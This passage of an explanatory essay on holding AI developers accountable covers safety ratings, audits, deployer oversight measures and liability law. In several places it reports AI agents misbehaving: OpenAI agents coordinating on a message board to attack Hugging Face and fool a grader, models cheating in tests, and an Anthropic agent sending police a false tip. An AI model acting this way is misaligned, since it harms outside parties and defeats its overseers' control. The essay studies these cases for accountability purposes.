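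The tests mattered only because OpenAI had set a standard, somebody reported that the model missed it, and the company's leaders accepted a delay. In April 2025 the company had gone ahead with GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Those doubts were vaguer and the model was less dangerous, so the two decisions are only roughly comparable. Still, they show that the outcome of a warning about alignment can depend heavily on how the developer responds.

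OpenAI's reasons for behaving differently are harder to determine. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, had already linked the company's slower pace to both the Hugging Face incident and the hacking abilities of its coming model. By late September, OpenAI also faced questions from senators and several state attorneys general. Its leaders could have made the same choice whether they sincerely wanted a safer model or feared another scandal. Outsiders also have to take the test results largely on trust, since OpenAI ran the tests and set the pass mark.

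### From one case to many

A well-investigated case can establish that a chain of events is possible and show how each step led to the next. Before July 2026, people could reasonably doubt that agents would form a large group on their own and attack an outside company to fool an automated grader, but they no longer can. The conditions that led to the attack are common enough to worry other developers, who also give their models difficult tasks, sometimes include broken ones by mistake, and reward success.

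One case cannot show how often this happens. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents from several leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These examples show that the problem is not unique to OpenAI's models, but, like the incident databases, they lack the total usage figures needed to calculate a rate.

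In the Hugging Face case, more than half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack. These agents ran on an unreleased model and had impossible tasks and exceptionally large reasoning budgets, so the figure would be a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's assistant behaves.

The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. The attack on Hugging Face became known because the victim detected it and the agents set off an alarm at OpenAI. A developer with weaker monitoring might have had a similar incident without knowing.

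Choosing cases by their outcome makes the people involved look more careless than they may have been. The alert on 27 June seems an obvious reason to stop the test, now that everyone knows what followed. Whether the on-call staff made a bad decision depends partly on how many similar alerts they had received and how many were harmless. Ignoring the only such alert that month would be hard to defend, but if there had been hundreds of harmless ones, the greater failure may have been a monitoring system that gave staff no way to distinguish the serious alerts.

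## Ratings of company conduct, and whether they measure it

Raters choose companies in advance, so they don't study only those whose failures became public. A rating also puts several companies on one scale, so a regulator or customer can compare them. But a rater usually sees much less of a company than an accident investigator does, and may instead measure how well the company describes its own conduct.

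### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI developers twice a year. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. The rating works like this:

1. The institute picks the companies. It chose nine, mostly those with the most capable models, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia.
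2. It chooses indicators, 37 of them in six domains. One is whether independent experts can test a model before its release, and another is the quality of the company's whistleblowing policy.
3. Its staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports and model benchmarks, in this case up to 3 June 2026. They also send each company a survey.
4. Outside experts grade the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Seven took part, each covering the domains they knew best. They applied absolute standards, so every company could in principle have earned an A.
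5. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score.

| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
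| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55. The published score is slightly higher, apparently because each letter grade is the reviewers' average rounded down. This rounding can make small differences look important. OpenAI missed an overall C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's report lists its grade as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

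The reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. Suppose a company earns an A (4.0) for its whistleblowing policy but an F (0) for punishing people who use it. A reviewer who gives the policy three-quarters of the weight would award 3.0, a B, while one who gives it a quarter would award 1.0, a D. The average is a C, a grade neither reviewer chose. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

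The domains count equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has only four. The weighting affects the lower half of the ranking. Averaging the letter grades without the current harms domain moves xAI from seventh place to fifth and leaves the top four unchanged.

#### What the reviewers could not see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence. It cannot verify their claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It also left out some important practices, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Safety culture may get too little credit because it is hard to document.

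A low grade can therefore mean that a company behaved badly or that it disclosed little. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information when they graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers more to reward. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company could have good safety practices and still reject that position.

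Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. Their concern probably matters most for the existential safety grades, where no company got more than a D+. A panel that thought catastrophe unlikely might have graded all nine companies more generously, though it would not necessarily have ranked them differently.

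A company's rank can also change between editions because the evidence or method has changed. In 2026 the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. In the same edition, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and skipped the survey for the first time. The fall may reflect worse conduct, including the sexualised images made by Grok, but readers cannot tell from the grades alone how much of it came from the changes in evidence and method.

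### Weakened pledges to pause

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

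How much safety the public lost depends on whether the companies would have kept the old pledges. A promise that a company would break under pressure offers little protection, and replacing it with a weaker one may only reveal the company's real position. Gan's estimate that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule also somewhat supports conditional pledges. But a firm public promise makes it harder for a company to change its mind later, whereas under conditional pledges no company has to stop if each waits for the others.

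In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would use it only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

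OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training that August without any such agreement. In this case its conduct was more cautious than its written commitments required. But the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the company could end it at any time. A binding pledge would have given outsiders grounds to object if OpenAI had resumed too early.

A company's written commitments may not describe what it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which committed in its safety framework to sharing the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

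### Paper, practice and outcomes

Written commitments, observed practice and outcomes are different kinds of evidence about a company. A promise to let outsiders test models is a commitment, and letting them run the tests is practice. Outcomes are what happens afterwards, such as how often the model misbehaves or how many people it harms.

| Instrument | What it covers | Main kind of evidence | Lowest and highest results |
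|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | A mixture of all three | 0.33 to 2.66, out of 4.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | Paper commitments | 8% to 34% |
| White House commitments scorecard | 16 companies | Practice that companies disclosed | 13% to 83% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 13 companies | Disclosure itself | 14 to 95, out of 100 |
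| Gray Swan cheating test | 20 models | Outcomes in simulated tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

The index mixes these kinds of evidence even though they may conflict. Its safety frameworks domain covers published policies, its risk assessment domain covers tests companies have run, and its current harms domain includes benchmark results and real incidents. Because the overall score is an average, a company can offset a poor record with good documents. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

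#### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored only the text of 12 safety frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for a framework that never mentioned the practice to 100% for one that described it in exemplary detail. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm promises.

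Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best version of each practice already in the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so every company could improve a lot by adopting existing practices.

The gap was largest for governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Companies can take these measures without solving an open problem in machine learning, so failing to take them is better evidence about a company's choices than lacking a reliable way to prevent models from deceiving people.

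These scores measure only whether a framework describes a practice, so a company could earn full credit for setting a precise danger threshold even if it were too high to catch anything dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest in the ranking, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026, which the index's reviewers criticised for weakening the company's pledge to pause.

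Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, the reverse of their order in the index. Meta's framework describes more concrete ways a catastrophe might happen, whereas Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. The index also considers research, testing and governance, where Google DeepMind does better. The index's safety frameworks domain draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two ratings would not be fully independent confirmation.

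#### Checking for evidence of practice

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and research on social risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for evidence that each of 16 companies had kept its promises. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. The average across all 16 was 53%.

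A "no" meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence from the company, even though most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. This is a particular problem for security. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero, but some may have had good defences that they kept secret to avoid helping thieves. Conversely, many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce them.

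Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%. Two people answering at random would agree on about half. The full team then settled the disagreements, many of which came from vague commitments, such as a promise to "protect children". Meta got the point for that promise because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. But a company can take real steps to protect children and still do them great harm, and in the index a reviewer criticised Meta's record on children's safety, citing a jury finding of $375 million.

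*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores developers on what they disclose about their data, their models and the models' effects. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. Transparency makes a company's conduct easier to judge, but it does not show that the conduct is good. IBM, for example, scored only 53% on the White House commitments.

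### Do better-rated companies make better-behaved models?

If a conduct rating measures something that affects safety, companies with higher scores should tend to have fewer bad outcomes. The cheating rates Gray Swan measured for AI agents allow a small test of this. Four developers have both an overall score in the index and a specific cheating rate in the results given earlier. In this table, rank 1 is best.

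| Developer | Rank in the index | Cheating rank, with Gemini 4 Neon for Google | Cheating rank, with Gemini 3.8 Flash for Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* developers, and *d* as the difference between a developer's two ranks, the formula is:

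correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With Gemini 4 Neon, only Anthropic and OpenAI differ in rank, each by one place. The squared differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, all four differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Even a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence with only four developers. There are 24 ways to rank them, and four of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a result at least that high one time in six. Only a perfect match, which has a one in 24 chance, would pass the usual 5% significance test.

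Z.ai can be added as a fifth developer, although its exact rate is unknown. InternetUA lists a Z.ai model among the open-weight models that Gray Swan tested, and Faisal reports that those models all cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. That puts Z.ai behind Gemini 4 Neon but ahead of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With five developers, the correlation is 0.9 using Neon, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but it is still 0.6 using Flash.

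The result depends heavily on which model represents each developer, because models from the same developer differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. If Opus 5 represents Anthropic and Neon represents Google, the correlation among the original four drops to 0.4. A fair test would apply the same rule to every developer, such as using its newest model or averaging its models, weighted by usage.

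The order at the top is uncertain as well. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's cybersecurity tests, which ran each model 475 times. Swapping those two companies in the first comparison would raise the 0.8 to a perfect 1.

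The index also includes benchmarks of model behaviour, so the test partly compares models with models instead of conduct with models, as intended. This overlap doesn't explain the result, because the four developers keep the same order without the current harms domain. The reviewers' evidence also ended in June, months before the release of Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so those models' behaviour could not have influenced the grades.

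A stronger correlation wouldn't show that good conduct produces aligned models. A company with more money and skilled staff may write better policies and train better models, without the policies improving the models. The result could also differ for another kind of behaviour. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to hidden malicious instructions in Gray Swan's tests.

The attack on Hugging Face is a separate check on the index. OpenAI shared the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+, shortly before its agents broke out of a test. The Future of Life Institute credited it with broad tests and varied outside evaluators. But the reviewers also noted OpenAI's disclosure that external testing of a model was complete only after staff had been using it widely for some time, which left the risks of that internal use largely unexamined. The grade was a reasonable way to compare OpenAI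 with its rivals, but it would have been a poor basis for trusting the company's containment.

### Measuring deployers

All these ratings focus on companies that develop or supply AI. Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add safety controls suited to their own setting. Some safeguards do belong with those businesses, but this supports Mistral's safety record only if its customers add them, and no comparable index covers those customers.

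New York City's hiring law shows how hard it is to find out what deployers do. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to select job applicants or staff must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the people affected. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio but not to stop using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

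Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was exempt or non-compliant.

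A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists.

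Better measures would record what deployers do each day. These four would suit a bank, an employer or a hospital:

| Measure | What to record | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed oversight | Decisions per reviewer per hour, and whether reviewers can stop the system | A large team might still approve everything |
| Retained logs | The share of randomly chosen past decisions that the deployer can reconstruct | Nobody may read the logs until something goes wrong |
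| Override rate | How often reviewers reverse the system's decision | A low rate may mean a reliable system or inattentive reviewers |
| Incident reports | Incidents per million uses, and how many the deployer found before a customer complained | A deployer that looks harder will find more |

Staffing is the easiest aspect of conduct to check. A bank may say that a person approves every transfer its AI assistant suggests. If one employee handles 400 transfers in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, including time to look at the customer's account. An auditor could work this out from a staff rota and a transaction count, without access to the model.

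Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers at each of two banks look at 10,000 suggestions and correctly reverse 90, an override rate of 0.9%. At the first bank the assistant made 100 mistakes, so the reviewers caught 90% of them. At the second it made 1,000, and they caught 9%. To estimate how many mistakes its reviewers catch, a bank could slip some deliberately wrong suggestions into the queue, with a safeguard to prevent any real payment, and count how many are reversed. Airports use the same method when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

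To check a deployer's logs, an auditor could choose 50 of the system's decisions from the previous year at random and require the deployer to produce, for each one, the instructions, the information the system had, the action it took and the name of anyone who approved it. This would reveal missing records, so the deployer could start keeping them before an accident.

Incident reports need the most care, because a simple count of incidents rewards deployers for not looking for them. A regulator could reward deployers for finding problems themselves and reporting them quickly, and penalise concealing an incident more heavily than the incident itself. The regulator would also need to know how much each deployer uses its system.

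Deployers would learn to perform well on any measure that carried consequences. A bank might hire reviewers who are good at spotting planted errors and little else. Changing the planted errors and checking a random sample of real decisions would make this harder. New York's experience suggests that the rules should determine who is covered based on what a tool does, and that inspectors shouldn't wait for complaints.

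### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor with access to a company's staff and records can check what an outside rater has to take on trust. Such audits are still rare among developers. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic now commits to third-party review in its framework, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for them.

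An independent audit can still achieve little. New York's law requires an independent auditor but lets employers decide whether they need one. An auditor of an AI developer might similarly confirm that the company followed its own framework without considering whether the framework was adequate. To assess conduct, the auditor would need to examine near misses, warnings that staff overruled, and releases that went ahead despite doubts. At OpenAI, such an audit might have uncovered the agents' message board before the July attack.

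Auditors can ask only about what they suspect, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers. An employee may know that a reassuring test result left out the worst runs, or that managers changed a threshold after a model had crossed it. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details in other ways. Even the best policies contained almost nothing about how the company would investigate a complaint or check that its whistleblowing system worked.

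A company's policy also doesn't show whether the company follows it. Reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. The number of complaints is no better a measure, because a company with none may have no problems or may have frightened its staff into silence. An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they would report a safety concern, whether they had ever reported one, and what happened next.

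#### Who pays the auditor

Developers often pay the people who evaluate them. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered outside testers compensation, and that other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. Payment doesn't prove bias, but a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Unpaid testers have a similar incentive if the developer can refuse them access next time, as METR's investigators acknowledged after their work at OpenAI.

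Independent raters have commercial ties too. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Nvidia has still done badly in Gray Swan's published results, where attackers using hidden instructions succeeded against one of its models in 94.3% of cases when they had 15 attempts. Publishing the data for every model also makes favouritism easier to detect.

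An AI industry standards body, an idea under discussion in September 2026, could set common requirements for its members and choose their auditors. The American nuclear industry has a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Power companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have threatened them all. It inspects their plants and keeps its ratings private, but the ratings can affect what a plant pays for insurance. A government regulator can also shut a plant down. Without financial consequences or a regulator behind it, an AI standards body would have less influence over a member that ignored its advice. Members might also vote for standards they already met.

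A field experiment suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some plants to a new system in which auditors were chosen at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

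AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator assigning the auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment would be enough without the rechecks. The rechecks worked because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. In AI, a second auditor could rerun a cheating test or request the same sample of logs, but two honest auditors might still disagree about whether a company's safety culture was adequate.

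## How law and formal methods divide responsibility

An audit can show that a company neglected its safeguards, but the law determines what the company owes as a result. Some laws set duties for developers and deployers before any harm occurs, and others determine who pays for it afterwards.

### Duties along the chain

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties that depend on the system's purpose. A system that judges whether people qualify for a loan counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and make human oversight possible. A bank that uses it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. An assistant that only handles card payments would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would mainly require that customers know they are dealing with AI.

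A deployer can also become a provider. For example, a bank that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the code divides responsibility inside a company. The developer must name who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. It must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Clear roles like these might have helped OpenAI, whose on-call staff knew about the agents' message board before the leaders handling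 the July incident did.

The EU had begun enforcing parts of the Act by August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), but the rules for high-risk systems were still to come. Most of those rules were originally due to take effect that month.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that these incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law gives injured people no new right to compensation. A developer can comply by following a weak framework. But if it breaks its published promises, the breach is useful evidence for someone suing it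 for negligence.

Another California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The law does not specify how the developer and the deployer should divide liability. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, several other states have considered bills that reject a similar argument, that a chatbot is a separate legal entity.

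| Law | Whom it covers | Main effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Safety duties, backed by fines | Partly in force, with high-risk duties still to come |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Companies that make or sell products, including AI | Compensation without proof of carelessness | Due in national law by 9 December |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and incident reports | In force since January |
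| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January |

### Who pays in Europe

The Product Liability Directive is the only one of these four laws that is mainly about compensating victims. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, and the 2024 revision makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The developer of a defective model inside that agent can be liable too, as the maker of a component.

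The directive does not cover purely financial losses, though it may help someone if a health chatbot's advice puts them in hospital. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. If the bank's assistant sends a customer's rent to the wrong account, the customer has to rely on contract or banking law.

It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if the technology is too complex for the victim to explain. But a company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence when training produces misalignment that no existing test could have found.

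The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies for carelessness, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. The centrist parties allied with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member who wants them argued that dangerous products shouldn't be considered innovative.

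### What each liability rule rewards

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Joint and several liability applies when more than one company is liable for the same harm. The victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares.

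The bank example shows how these rules can change behaviour. As before, all three faults are present, the chance of serious harm is 50%, and the repairs cost 40 units for the model, 10 for the developer's safeguards and 5 for the bank's oversight. Suppose serious harm would cost customers 100 units, both companies can pay, and each minimises its own costs without making a deal with the other.

| Rule | What the companies repair | Risk left | Repairs plus expected harm |
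|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | 50% | 50 |
| Strict liability for the bank | Oversight | 20% | 25 |
| Strict liability for the developer | Safeguards | 10% | 20 |
| Strict liability, with the developer paying 75% and the bank 25% | Safeguards | 10% | 20 |
| Negligence, with safeguards and oversight as the standard of care | Safeguards and oversight | 2% | 17 |

A negligence rule works best here because a company that falls below the standard pays for all the harm that follows. Once the developer has added its safeguards, the bank can reduce the expected harm from 10 units to 2 by spending 5 units on oversight. This saves 8 units for a bank that would pay for all the harm, but only 2 for a bank that would pay for a quarter of it, so the second bank would not add oversight.

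No other fixed split works either. The developer must bear at least 56% of the harm before it will add its safeguards on top of the bank's oversight, and the bank must bear at least 62.5% before it will add oversight on top of the safeguards. Those shares total about 118%, so a rule that divides 100% of the damages between the two companies cannot give both enough reason to act.

The negligence result depends on the court knowing the right standard. If the court required only oversight, the developer could omit its safeguards and owe nothing. Negligence also gives a company little reason to exceed the standard. Customers bear the remaining 2% risk, which comes from the model, so the developer gains nothing by finding a cheaper way to align the model. If the developer were strictly liable, it would repair the model instead of adding safeguards once the cost of repair fell from 40 units to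 below 17.

Joint and several liability makes companies care about whom they work with. Suppose a court holds the developer 75% responsible and the bank 25% responsible for a loss of 100 units, and the developer is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victims get 25 units from the bank. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all 100 from the bank. Banks would have a reason to avoid developers that might be unable to pay, but a wealthy developer might also refuse to supply small start-ups.

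### The push for strict liability

Strict liability for AI gained support in the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible if the tiger hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

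American courts already apply strict liability to ultrahazardous activities, which remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) presents strict liability as a way to move risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI.

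*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) describes a model bill, published in July, that would make those who develop and release the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few labs have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that can do little to test or repair the model. In the bank example, making the bank liable instead of the developer raises the remaining risk from 10% to 20%.

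Even developers can be slow to find out what their systems have done. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and tried to fill in American visa applications. Anthropic seems to have discovered this months later, while reviewing its logs. Anyone harmed could hardly have shown that Anthropic was careless. Strict liability would have removed the need to prove carelessness, but the victim would still have had to show that Anthropic's agent caused the harm.

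#### Objections

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Product liability law may not provide it either. For decades, American manufacturers could be strictly liable for dangerous designs. Since an influential restatement of the law in 1998, courts have often weighed a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*. Advocates of strict liability therefore probably need new legislation. Calo thinks liability for negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

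Strict liability might also fail to deter the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it has. This is a particular problem for the July model bill, which covers only catastrophic harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the limit of the policy.

Kahn is also concerned that strict liability could curtail open models. A developer that has published a model's weights has little control over how people use it, and if the model is free, the developer has no sales to cover the damages. If 10,000 businesses used a free model and each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $5 million of harm, the developer would face expected damages of $5 million.

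Lawmakers could exempt open models, as the EU directive does for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But an exemption could encourage a developer to publish a dangerous model instead of hosting it. The rule's effect on publication therefore depends on who remains liable once the weights are public.

The other concern is that AI companies might move into their customers' business. A developer that must pay for a bank's mistakes may prefer to run the banking service itself. In the worked example, this would make customers safer, because one company would control all three repairs and bear all the harm. It would therefore add both safeguards and oversight, leaving a 2% risk. But it would also reduce competition and put more of the economy in the hands of a few AI companies. Developers could avoid taking over the service by requiring oversight in their contracts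 and checking that it happens. This would be worthwhile for them, since paying the bank 5 units would reduce expected harm by 8.

Liability also works mainly by making companies fear having to pay later, which is a serious limitation if a failure could be too large for any payment to make up for. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause but criticises people who use liability as an argument against regulation.

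### A jury that set percentages

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. On 1 August 2025 the jury found that a defect was a legal cause of the crash. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Exlitem.

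The jury valued the victims' and families' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's third was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly twice the full value of the losses, although the jury had assigned most of the fault to McGee. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, under which the plaintiffs could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, leaving Tesla to seek the other $86 million from McGee.

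The percentages are the jury's judgement of fault, not but-for effects. The crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, and automatic braking might also have prevented it. The but-for effects could therefore have totalled far more than 100%, but the jury had to divide 100% between the two.

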